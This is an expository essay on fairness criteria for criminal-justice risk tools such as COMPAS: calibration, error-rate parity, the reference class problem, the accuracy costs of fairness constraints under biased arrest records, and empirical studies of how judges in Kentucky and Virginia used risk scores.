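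| Race | Age | Probability for men | Probability for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 35 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Black** | 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **White** | 35 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **White** | 20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The score is calibrated by race, since the average is 0.8 for both Black and white people. It is also calibrated by age, and within each combination of race and age. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 0.925 for men and 0.675 for women.

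Emily is white, 20 and female. Her score of 8 corresponds to a probability of 0.8 if we class her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 0.675 as a woman, and 0.7 as all three. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century, Hans Reichenbach named it, and Alan Hájek has argued that it affects every major interpretation of probability. It also affects the statement that 45 in 100 people with records "like" the burglar's will be rearrested, because "like" doesn't specify which similarities count. Always choosing the narrowest group doesn't fully solve the problem, because each further fact about Emily, such as a disability, makes the group smaller until there is nobody left to count.

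The choice of group has practical consequences. A judge with a threshold of 0.75 who took every score of 8 to mean a risk of 0.8 would detain everyone in the table. But the actual risk is below that threshold for three of the four groups of women, and for none of the groups of men. The judge would treat most of the women too harshly, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated by race.

Hu concludes that calibration by race determines what everyone's score means only if race is the right reference class for everyone, so that no further fact about anybody would change the estimate. Nobody believes this condition holds, and discovering a general method for finding each person's reference class would not help. A judge who had such a method could look up the right probability directly and would not need the assurance that calibration is supposed to give.

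A defender of calibration might say that it makes scores mean the same thing for groups, not for individuals. Hu replies that this is little comfort to someone whose own score is misleading, since the tool scores people and there is no such thing as a "woman score". The defender might also say that calibration protects people from unfairness due to their membership in a particular group. Hu answers that a table of scores and outcomes doesn't show why a person's score is wrong, so it can't show that the person's race was the reason.

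Computer scientists have developed a more technical answer, called multicalibration, which calibrates a tool for many overlapping groups at once. In Hu's example, it would correct the scores for women. Hu accepts that multicalibration can make predictions more accurate, but says it makes scores mean the same thing for everyone only to the extent that it comes close to solving the reference class problem.

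A defender can also make the weaker claim that if scores are calibrated by race, a judge who knows only a person's score has no reason to change the estimate after learning the person's race. This is true whatever Emily's real probability is, so it doesn't depend on solving the reference class problem. But race does matter to a judge who also knows age and sex. Among 35-year-old women in the table, the probability is 0.8 for Black women and 0.6 for white women. Calibration by race rules out one simple kind of systematic error, and Hu leaves open the possibility of using it as a diagnostic check.

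### Getting the averages right

Benjamin Eva thinks calibration demands too much and proposes a criterion he calls base-rate tracking, under which differences between groups' average scores should match differences between their base rates. His case against calibration, which Hu reproduces, concerns a tool that scores drivers by their credit history. There are four kinds of drivers, all equally common.

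| Drivers | Actual risk | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| **Young, good credit** | 3.75% | 5% |
| **Young, bad credit** | 3.75% | 10% |
| **Old, good credit** | 2.5% | 5% |
| **Old, bad credit** | 5% | 10% |

These scores aren't calibrated by age, since a score of 5 per cent corresponds to a risk of 3.75 per cent for young drivers and 2.5 per cent for old ones. At a score of 10 per cent, the error favours old drivers instead. The two errors cancel out, so young and old drivers have the same average risk and the same average score. Eva concludes that the tool is fair to both age groups, so calibration can't be necessary for fairness.

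Hu is unconvinced, with good reason. Credit history doesn't predict young drivers' accidents, yet a young driver with bad credit gets twice the score of an equally safe young driver with good credit. Old drivers with bad credit get scores that are too low for their risk, but that doesn't help an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a riskier young driver with good credit.

Eva's criterion rests on the intuition that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether this intuition is universal. Airports screen everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something dangerous, and many people think this is fairer than screening only the riskier ones.

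Base-rate tracking follows from calibration within groups, because calibrated scores average to the base rate in each group. Neither is enough for fairness, because a court that gave everyone the base rate of their race as a score would satisfy both criteria while judging people only by race.

### From beliefs to decisions

A common objection to all these criteria is that a score harms nobody until someone uses it. Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that equal predictive accuracy concerns what we should believe, whereas fairness usually concerns what we do. For example, a juror who is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful award of damages.

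Belief and action are harder to separate than this suggests. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, imagines that a score of 8 means an 80 per cent chance of rearrest for white defendants and a 60 per cent chance for Black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this detains everyone with an 8. Among them, 40 per cent of the Black defendants would not have been rearrested, compared with 20 per cent of the white defendants. In effect, the judge sets a lower risk threshold for Black defendants, and so treats wrongly detaining them as less serious. This is a better argument for calibration than the claim about meaning, because it identifies who is harmed and how.

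Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. COMPAS's false positive rate was 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants, but about half its false negative rate for white defendants. It looks as if someone had decided that detaining a harmless person mattered far less if the person was Black than if the person was white. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King (2025) similarly think that fairness requires a decision-maker to care equally about each group, and they treat unequal ratios as prima facie evidence that the decision-maker doesn't.

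Hellman concedes that even if a court applies one threshold to everyone, a group with a higher base rate will tend to have more false positives and fewer false negatives. In Hedden's example, the ratio of false positives to false negatives is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the algorithm applies the same rule in both. Hellman therefore says that unequal ratios suggest unfairness but do not constitute it. They give an agency a reason to check whether its records are biased and whether it is compounding an earlier injustice. For example, if people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them penalizes them for a wrong that someone else did to them.

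Both worries are serious, but they concern where the base rates came from, so a gap in base rates is a more direct warning than a gap in error ratios. Equal ratios aren't very reassuring either. Suppose a court pays for good records on one group and neglects the other. Both of its error rates might be 10 per cent for the first group and 40 per cent for the second. The ratio would be 1 for each group, even though the court plainly doesn't care about them equally.

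How much an error matters morally also depends on how the score is used. If an agency used COMPAS to offer people help instead of detaining them, a false positive would be a benefit, and Black defendants would receive it more often. Long imagines the state giving cash to everyone at high risk of rearrest. With calibrated scores, equalising the false positive rates would mean setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some would be refused money that white defendants at the same risk would get. Long does not object to separate thresholds in themselves. He argues that if detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, that harm, rather than the difference in base rates, is a reason to require a higher score before detaining them.

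Hedden, like the economists Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, thinks it may be better to leave a sound predictor alone and instead change the thresholds or the conditions that make some groups riskier. For example, if a congestion charge falls hardest on poor drivers, a city can keep the charge and cut those drivers' taxes. But where such measures are politically impossible, he thinks there is sometimes good reason to change or abandon even a fair tool.

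### The complaint of a student called Filbert

Long's main argument against equal false positive rates uses the example of a course with two discussion sections. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 Bs in Section 2, 4 of them by mistake, so a B is correct 80 per cent of the time in both sections. But 10 per cent of the papers that deserve an A in Section 1 wrongly get a B, compared with 40 per cent in Section 2. Filbert, one of the four students wrongly given a B in Section 2, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section.

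Long says that Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to his section. That is right if the teacher read every paper on its merits, since the same paper would have got the same B in Section 1. But something has to explain why the deserving papers in Section 2 so often looked like Bs. They must have been harder to recognise as As. (The As are not equally reliable, incidentally. By Long's figures, 18 of 20 are right in Section 1 and 6 of 10 in Section 2.)

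The explanation matters because a different sort of teacher would reverse the result. Suppose the teacher misjudges one paper in five at random. Every deserving student has the same 20 per cent chance of a wrongful B, so the error rates are equal. But a B is correct 67 per cent of the time in Section 1 and 89 per cent in Section 2. To make the Bs equally reliable, the teacher would have to mark more harshly in Section 2, where there are more weak papers. Students there could reasonably object that their grades should not depend on how well their classmates write.

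Calibration, then, doesn't seem necessary for fairness in every kind of assessment. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that we do not usually think a lack of calibration in hiring entails unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* makes a similar argument from the job market, but limits its claim to calibration failures that, like the random teacher's, come from different base rates.

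Defenders of calibration can answer that a grade evaluates work already done, while a risk score estimates what will happen. If so, different kinds of assessment need different standards of fairness. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that takes this view of different kinds of prediction. The position is sensible, but it gives up the idea that one formula defines fairness for all algorithms.

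### When honest people can't prove it

David Gray Grant argues that fairness requires equalized odds. Part of his case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, is a problem he calls evidentiary unfairness. Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, such as a home in a prosperous neighbourhood, so those who would repay a loan find it hard to show that they would.

This can happen even if a tool is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a bank scores 1,000 people from each of two groups on the length of their credit history. In both groups, half the people with a short history default, and a tenth of those with a long history do. The bank gives people with a short history a score of 0.50 and people with a long history a score of 0.10, and it refuses everyone with a 0.50.

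| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Short history** | 500 people, 250 default | 100 people, 50 default |
| **Long history** | 500 people, 50 default | 900 people, 90 default |
| **People who would repay** | 700 | 860 |
| **Of those, refused a loan** | 250 (36%) | 50 (6%) |

The bank uses one threshold, ignores group membership and reports the right probability for everyone it scores, given what it knows. A reliable borrower in group A is still about six times as likely to be refused as one in group B.

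Whether this is unfair depends on facts that aren't in the table. Banks may have refused for decades to open accounts for members of group A, leaving few of them with a chance to build up a history. Or group A may consist of 19-year-olds, who will have a longer history in time. The numbers could be identical in both cases, but the complaint is much stronger in the first. This counts against both requiring equal error rates in every setting and dismissing them as irrelevant.

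Seth Lazar and Jake Stone build such facts into their account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of their 2023 paper, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and could be improved without unreasonably compromising its predictions for the advantaged group. They call their approach "situated predictive justice" because past injustice can give us reasons to care about a difference in accuracy that we might not otherwise have. Someone who knowingly uses a model that works badly for people society has already wronged helps to keep that injustice going.

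The bank is wrong about 30 per cent of group A and 14 per cent of group B, so it meets the first part of their test. The second part depends on whether better evidence is available. If records of rent payments would identify many of the 250 reliable borrowers, the bank should collect them. That would be better than relaxing the threshold for all of group A, which would also give loans to 250 people who will default. Long could agree, since he thinks people have a complaint if a procedure exposes them to more risk of error than necessary, even if it is calibrated.

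Grant's problem can arise in the bank example but not in Hedden's rooms. Every coin there has its true chance printed on it, so no one is a better prospect than the evidence suggests. Hedden acknowledges that room membership, unlike race, is not a basis of oppression and doesn't affect people's features. He rightly replies that one invented case is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary for fairness. But such a case can't show that unequal error rates are harmless between races in a country where one race has had less chance to acquire good evidence.

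### Is a race separable from its correlates?

Some philosophers try to settle the matter by comparing people who differ only in race. Fabian Beigang's 2023 proposal, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is to match people from two groups who are alike in every other respect, then check whether predictive parity and equalized odds hold between the matched groups. In the bank example, matching removes the gap because someone in group A with a short history is paired with someone in group B with a short history, and the bank refuses both.

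This result depends on treating a short credit history as separate from membership in group A. If banks shut members of group A out for decades, one could argue that being shut out is part of belonging to group A in that society. Matching people on credit history would then remove some of what the comparison is meant to detect. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that an algorithm may use sex even if the data doesn't record it. For example, it might learn that people who studied mathematics make good programmers. If society steers boys towards mathematics and girls away from it, a degree in mathematics is partly a fact about sex. Naftali Weinberger replied in 2022 that we can still study discrimination causally by looking at the *signals* of race or sex.

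The view that race is socially constructed is more persuasive in its weaker form, which implies that anyone who "adjusts for" income, arrests or credit history before looking for a racial gap has decided that these are not part of the disadvantage in question. They should be ready to defend that decision, because a statistical test can't settle it. The strong form implies that parity between labels in a data set shows nothing about fairness between real races, which goes too far. The bank refused 250 reliable people in group A and 50 in group B, and those refusals matter whichever theory of group A is correct.

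### Evidence about fairness

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher explains why researchers came to call these criteria definitions. Someone who calls a finished tool unfair because it fails a criterion treats the criterion as necessary for fairness. A developer who builds the criterion into training and then calls the result fair treats the criterion as sufficient. A condition that is both necessary and sufficient is a definition. But there are counterexamples to both uses, so Fleisher proposes that meeting or violating a criterion is at most evidence of fairness or unfairness, and that its relevance depends on the tool's task and on what people know about the setting.

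This fits the cases better than any of the proposed definitions, although some criteria are more informative than others. Violating calibration within groups is strong evidence of unfairness if officials take the scores at face value and act on them, as Long's judge does. Meeting it is weak evidence of fairness, because Fleisher notes that ordinary machine learning often produces calibrated scores without special effort, and scoring people by race alone can produce them too.

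Unequal error rates are weaker evidence of unfairness than ProPublica supposed, because an imperfect tool can be expected to produce them whenever base rates differ. They are stronger evidence if the people wrongly flagged had less opportunity to prove themselves, or if an agency could have identified them with evidence it chose not to collect. Error ratios have the same weakness and can also hide simple neglect. Base-rate tracking can reveal that a tool is skewed against a whole group, but it misses errors that cancel out within the group. Demographic parity neither defines fairness nor provides good evidence of it when the task is to predict risk, since even a tool that correctly predicted every crime would violate it if base rates differed.

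Lazar and Stone come closest to explaining what is wrong in the hard cases. But their test is not purely statistical, because a table of predictions and outcomes doesn't show whether a group has suffered injustice or what would be unreasonable to ask of everyone else.

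## Does making a tool fairer make it less accurate?

Lazar and Stone would excuse an agency from improving its predictions for a disadvantaged group if the resulting loss to everyone else were unreasonable. Many statisticians think there is nearly always some loss, because a tool that has to satisfy a fairness criterion can't also be as accurate as possible.

### The argument from constraints

A developer who wants the most accurate tool considers every rule she could use and picks the one with the fewest errors. If she also requires equal false positive rates, she can choose only from the rules that meet this requirement. The best of those can't be more accurate than the best of all the rules, just as the tallest left-handed pupil in a school can't be taller than the tallest pupil. This requirement therefore reduces accuracy unless one of the most accurate rules already meets it.

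The mathematics is beyond dispute, but it compares rules by one measure on one set of records. To draw a conclusion about real tools, we have to assume that the recorded outcome is the one the agency cares about, and that the unconstrained tool is the best available, not just the one the developer built. The guarantee also covers only the records the developer searched, so the constrained tool may turn out to be more accurate on different people.

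How much accuracy a tool loses also depends on the fairness criterion. True probabilities are calibrated in every group, so a perfect estimator can satisfy calibration within groups without losing any accuracy. The argument that fairness reduces accuracy applies mainly to demographic parity and equal error rates.

Berk and colleagues gave a standard statement of the trade-off in their 2017 survey. They point out that if race or sex helps to predict the outcome, a tool that ignores it will make more mistakes. The loss of accuracy from a fairness adjustment depends on the method. Changing only the forecasts that were little better than a coin toss may reduce accuracy very little. Randomly switching labels until the error rates match tends to reduce accuracy to the level of the group that the tool predicts worst. Berk and colleagues note that everyone may at least be equally worse off.

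The survey's own data cover about 20,000 people facing a first court hearing. The researchers adjusted their model until a forecast of no violent arrest was about equally reliable for Black and white people (93 and 94 per cent). The model then wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the Black people who had no violent arrest, and 2 per cent of the white people who had none. These results show that two kinds of fairness conflict, but without results for an unadjusted model they don't show how much either kind reduces accuracy.

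### The estimates for Broward County

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, did estimate a price. They define the value of a detention policy as

violent crimes prevented − c × number of people detained,

where c is the harm of one detention, measured in violent crimes. Without a fairness requirement, the best policy is the familiar threshold rule, with c as the threshold. They prove that under demographic parity or equal false positive rates, the best policy still uses thresholds, but generally a different one for each race.

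They tested this on ProPublica's records of 3,377 Black and white defendants, using arrest for a violent crime within two years as the outcome. They trained their own model without race and compared policies that each detained 30 per cent of defendants, the same share that COMPAS scored as medium or high for violence. The figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

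| Requirement | Share of detainees whom the safest policy would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **Demographic parity** | 17% | 9% |
| **Equal false positive rates** | 14% | 7% |
| **Equal detention rates for people with similar numbers of prior convictions** | 10% | 4% |

If a court detained 300 of 1,000 defendants under demographic parity, about 51 of those detained would be people whom the safest policy would release. The court would release 51 riskier people in their place.

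These percentages compare simulated policies with each other, not with what judges were doing. Berk and colleagues say the practical benchmark is current practice. A court could adopt a constrained tool, fall short of the safest policy by 7 per cent, and still prevent more crime than its judges did unaided.

COMPAS was also not the best available predictor. The researchers' ordinary statistical model had an ROC area of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. When a tool is less accurate than the best available model, a developer may be able to make it both fairer and more accurate. As the previous sections showed, she may also find an equally accurate model that treats the groups more alike.

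Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an extreme example of a tool that is both less fair and less accurate than it could be. Suppose 20 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains anyone with a risk score above 30 per cent. A malicious official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10, 20 or 40 per cent, but gives every white defendant a score of 20 per cent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Using prior arrests for white defendants too would make the tool more accurate and less discriminatory.

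### When the arrest records are wrong

The other assumption, that the recorded outcome is the right one, can reverse the result. Suppose that 200 people from each of two groups leave prison. In each group, 100 people have a long criminal record, and 70 of them will offend again. The other 100 have a short record, and 40 of them will offend again. In group A, the police arrest exactly the people who offend. In group B, they arrest everyone who offends and one in five of those who don't. They therefore arrest 76 people with a long record and 52 with a short one in group B.

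A developer who treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad trains a tool to predict arrest. It flags every kind of person who is more likely than not to be arrested, which means people with long records in group A and everyone in group B. If she requires equal false positive rates for the two groups, the most accurate rule flags only the people in each group who have long records. Among people who are not arrested, it flags 30 of 90 in group A and 24 of 72 in group B, a third of each.

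| | Correct out of 400, judged by arrests | Correct out of 400, judged by offences |
|---|---|---|
| **No fairness requirement** | 258 | 240 |
| **Equal false positive rates** | 254 | 260 |

The requirement makes the tool wrong about four more people if we measure accuracy by arrests. If we measure it by offences, the tool is right about 20 more, because it clears the 100 people in group B with short records, and 60 of them will not offend.

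Now suppose that every arrest in group B was correct, so that 76 and 52 people had offended. The arrest records haven't changed, so the developer builds the same two tools. But by either measure, the requirement now reduces the number of correct classifications by four. She could not determine from the arrest records which case she is in. If the police catch every offender, the requirement improves accuracy when as few as 3 of the 52 arrests are mistaken.

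Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, two groups have the same true base rate, but some of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes are wrongly recorded as bad or left out of the data. A requirement called equal opportunity, which in the parole example means equal false positive rates, can then lead a developer to the rule that is most accurate about the true outcomes. The result requires plenty of data, outcomes that are not too noisy, and a large enough advantaged group.

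The method works because the false arrests fall at random on people who did nothing wrong. Those whose records stay clean are a representative sample of everyone in the group who didn't offend, so a false positive rate calculated from them is correct. Equalized odds is less reliable because it also compares people who were arrested, and some of those in group B are innocent. The better rule in the example would fail this test because it flags 64 per cent of the people arrested in group A and 59 per cent in group B.

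*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma 2023) extends the theorem to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate rule is itself fair and robust. This demanding condition holds in the first version of the example but fails in the second, and the developer has to decide whether it holds before she knows whether the constraint will help.

Researchers can check the theory when they have two sets of outcomes for the same people, one biased and one not. *ABCFair* (2024) used school performance data of this kind and trained models on the biased outcomes. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased outcomes but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. The methods that seemed to best balance fairness and accuracy on the biased outcomes did worse on the unbiased ones. These results are good evidence that the usual practice of testing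 on biased outcomes can mislead, but they don't show how biased arrest records are.

Correcting one defect in the records may leave another uncorrected. *How to be fair?* (2024) discusses experiments by Wick and colleagues, who deliberately corrupted data and concluded that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a false notion. Their fairness methods worked less well when the defect was in which people the data included. All but one of the methods "succumb to selection bias", and the exception also learned from people without recorded outcomes.

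### Has the cost been overstated?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply the argument about bad records to COMPAS. They say that critics of fairness constraints measure lost accuracy the wrong way, because a tool can get worse at predicting arrests without getting worse at predicting crime.

They used a data set of 60,789 COMPAS scores and trained a model to reproduce COMPAS's own high or low label. Then they looked for versions that met a fairness requirement, and compared the results with follow-up records of who reoffended within two years. The table gives the counts for 621 Black people and 623 others. (The article's appendix treats a low-risk label as the positive one. Here a flag means high risk, as before.)

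| | Before demographic parity | After | Before equalized odds | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Black people flagged** | 218 | 14 | 296 | 156 |
| **Others flagged** | 82 | 9 | 135 | 63 |
| **Wrong flags** | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| **Missed reoffenders** | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| **Accuracy for Black people** | 72.6% | 59.4% | 74.6% | 74.2% |
| **Accuracy for others** | 75.8% | 72.4% | 78.5% | 77.5% |

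The model with demographic parity achieves it by flagging almost nobody. It clears 1,221 of the 1,244 people and misses 421 of the 441 who reoffended. Equalized odds barely changes accuracy, but only because the model wrongly flags 102 fewer people while missing 110 more reoffenders. There is also still a large gap between groups in the follow-up records, where this model misses 51 per cent of Black reoffenders and 72 per cent of the others.

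None of these figures measures unrecorded offending or shows which arrests were mistaken. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai infer from other research that arrest data are biased against Black people, and concede that a fairness constraint could correct this bias too much or too little. They rightly call the gap between arrest and offending a factual matter, but their own data do not settle it, so they show only that the loss of accuracy could be overstated.

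The model with demographic parity classifies 103 fewer people correctly than the unconstrained model when both are judged against the records. Correcting one person's record can narrow that gap by at most two, so the model with demographic parity would be more accurate only if at least 52 people's records were wrong in ways that counted against it.

The kind of error also matters. Much of the evidence they cite concerns unequal detection. Black people make up 29 per cent of drug arrests, for example, but an estimated 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users. If those arrested did use drugs, their records are correct, and the missing records are those of white users the police never caught. In that case, the remedy would be to raise white people's scores, and a tool that flagged hardly anyone would be even less accurate about drug use than about arrests.

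Unequal detection supports a fairness requirement if the number of detention places is fixed, as in the Broward County estimates. If a court will detain 30 per cent of defendants anyway, and arrests understate the danger from white defendants, detaining more white and fewer Black defendants could prevent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that poor records could have this effect, but reply that this is less of a worry for violent crime, where the racial make-up of arrests roughly matches what victims report. There is also evidence that police may arrest a smaller share of Black than white violent offenders, so the charge of overstatement is more convincing for drug arrests than for the Broward County estimates.

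Mortgage lending offers a clearer example of why a fall in measured accuracy need not mean worse decisions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai summarise an earlier study in which Leying Zou and Khern-am-nuai trained a model on lenders' decisions from 2019. A fairness requirement raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494 and reduced accuracy for them by about 15 percentage points. But accuracy here meant agreement with the lenders' decisions. If the lenders had turned away reliable borrowers, disagreeing with those decisions was an improvement, and only repayment data could show whether they had.

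### Allowing a small gap

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose a compromise between the two aims. The developer would minimise

α × false negative rate + β × false positive rate,

averaged over the groups according to their size, while keeping any two groups' false negative rates within a tolerance τ of each other, perhaps 5 percentage points. The weights α and β express how bad each error is. A larger tolerance gives the developer more rules to choose from, so accuracy on the training records can only stay the same or rise.

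The formula printed for the final proposal leaves out false positives, although the text defines a weight for them. As printed, a tool that flagged everybody would get a perfect result. With the missing term added, the method is sensible but not very new, because Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already proved that separate thresholds remain the best policy when false positive rates may differ by a fixed amount.

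Wu and colleagues report no experiment, so it is unclear how much accuracy a given tolerance would save. They do point out that a single number for τ doesn't show which group gets the worse error rate. If a gap improves accuracy, the tool will tend to produce the largest gap that τ allows. A 5-point gap against people who are already disadvantaged is morally different from a 5-point gap in their favour, which might itself face a legal challenge as affirmative action.

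### What the word "cost" assumes

Meeting a fairness criterion makes a tool less accurate when the records are sound, the tool uses them well, and the most accurate rule breaks that criterion. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that this can happen even if two groups have the same average risk, because one group may have more people at the extremes. An agency must then accept more errors to meet the criterion. Berk and colleagues think the agency should say how many more armed robberies it will accept for a given reduction in the difference between groups.

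Whether to call those robberies the cost of fairness depends on one's starting point. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also describe the same choice in terms of the racial disparities that the safest policy produces, under the heading "The cost of public safety". That policy detains 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violent crime, it detains 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white defendants. Someone who starts from equal error rates could call this disparity the cost of preventing more crime. Someone who thinks fairness means one threshold for everyone would say that the safest policy is already fair, and that equalising error rates would make it less fair.

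Their formula also subtracts the same amount, c, for every detention. Long suggests that detention may do more damage to Black defendants and their communities. If a court included that extra damage in the formula, a higher threshold for Black defendants could be the best policy even without a fairness constraint. The higher threshold would lead to the same releases and the same crimes as before, but the formula would no longer count it as a loss.

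## Do risk tools change the people and institutions they assess?

A formula that subtracts some amount of harm for each detention still assumes that a defendant's chance of offending is the same whatever the court does to him, and that judges want the same things whether or not they see a score. If either assumption is false, using a tool can change the risk it measures or the court's aims.

In *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, Pruss argues that even an unbiased risk tool would commit a sentencing court to disputed views about how law works and what punishment is for. People who debate biased tools usually ask which values go into a tool, and assume that courts should adopt one once it is free of harmful values. Pruss thinks that tools also bring values into the court.

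### What sentencing by score takes for granted

Legal formalism is the view that legal texts have a definite meaning that judges can discover and apply, so each case has one correct outcome. In the early twentieth century, legal realists argued against this view that rules and precedents allow several readings, and that judges choose among them partly for reasons outside the texts. Pruss draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's middle position, on which legal principles constrain judges but judges still have to interpret them. A risk tool can't interpret anything. It gives the same result for the same inputs, even if the defendant's circumstances have changed in ways the inputs leave out. People who adopt a risk tool to remove judges' discretion therefore seem to assume that a mechanical procedure can find the right sentence.

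This is accurate about some reformers, but not about every use of a score. A laboratory gives the same alcohol reading for the same blood, and relying on that reading doesn't make a judge a formalist. A judge could likewise treat a score of 0.45 as one fact about the burglar and interpret the law as freely as before. Pruss accepts that the strength of the effect depends on how much scores influence judges, which is an empirical question.

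Her argument about punishment is stronger. Retributivists think a sentence should match what the offender deserves for the crime, while others think it should prevent future crime. COMPAS takes account of schooling and family relationships, which have little to do with what a burglar deserves. Giving him an extra year because he left school early makes sense only if the year is meant to prevent crime. But some theories of sentencing combine the two aims, as Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) point out in *Making a Murderer*. Desert might limit a sentence to between two and four years, for example, and risk might determine where in that range it falls.

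One objection is that American courts sentenced mechanically long before COMPAS. Under a 1984 law, federal judges had to follow guidelines that used a table of 258 boxes and a complicated series of rules to turn a defendant's criminal history into a sentence. Pruss replies that the guidelines applied only to sentencing, whereas the philosophical dispute over formalism is about how courts determine guilt. On her account, a risk score blurs this distinction because it brings a prediction of future guilt into the sentence for a present crime.

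The reply is not very convincing. Most tools predict arrests, and predicting that the police will arrest a man is not the same as finding him guilty. Pruss also concedes that judges used clinical opinion to consider the risk of reoffending before they had algorithms. Her point about the choice of inputs is a better answer. The guidelines excluded characteristics such as age, which their drafters thought had little moral significance, even if these helped to predict reoffending. A court that starts using a tool with such inputs changes which facts can lengthen a sentence, perhaps without anyone having argued for the change.

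### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky has used pretrial risk assessment since 1976. From March 2011, its tool gave each defendant up to 24 points. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges could already see these levels in June 2011, when a new policy began recommending that they not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. The scoring method did not change.

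This let Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The recommendation contained no new information about the defendant, so it should have made no difference if judges used the tool only for information.

Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50 per cent relative to those for high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. Albright also compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it, before and after the change, and found a rise of about 40 per cent. The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of this rise might have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants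 near the line. If judges had previously set no money bail for 40 in 100 such defendants, they would now set none for 52 to 56.

Albright suggests that recommendations reduce the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. The results fit this explanation, although some judges may have just deferred to official advice.

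Elections also affect how judges use recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

For supporters of the separation view, the Kentucky results are a reason to print the probability without a recommendation. But without the protection of a recommendation, a judge may take most of the blame for a release that goes wrong and very little for an unnecessary detention. Showing the probability alone does not remove this incentive to detain.

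### One tool, different courts

Risk assessment in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than Black ones, according to a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson quoted in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025). The main reason was that judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within the same county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release.

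Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and an urban county has 500 of each. The release rate rises by 20 percentage points in the rural county and by 5 in the urban one. Across both counties, the rate rises by about 15 points for white defendants and 7.5 for Black defendants, even though each county treated both groups alike. An audit of the tool's scores would not reveal this difference.

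Judges may also respond differently to the same label depending on the defendant's race. The Intercept (2020) reports on a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges overrode "moderate risk" labels to set cash bail more often for Black defendants. Differences between counties could explain part of that gap too, but judges could also have found the label less reassuring when the defendant was Black.

### Sentencing in Virginia

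Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to imprisonment. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Even so, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

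Sentences rose for people with high scores and fell for people with low ones, so total imprisonment stayed about the same. If the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, crime should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they get higher scores, but judges have long been more lenient with them because they consider them less blameworthy. The table shows how the tool changed the treatment of young defendants relative to older ones, and what a simulation predicts would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

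| | Chance of imprisonment | Length of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| **As judges used the tool** | 4 points higher | 12% longer |
| **With full compliance** | 15 points higher | 53% longer |

These figures partly support Pruss. The tool moved sentencing towards crime control, to the disadvantage of young people, but judges resisted most of the change. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that if judges had followed the tool strictly, incarceration would have fallen overall, although sentences for young people would have increased.

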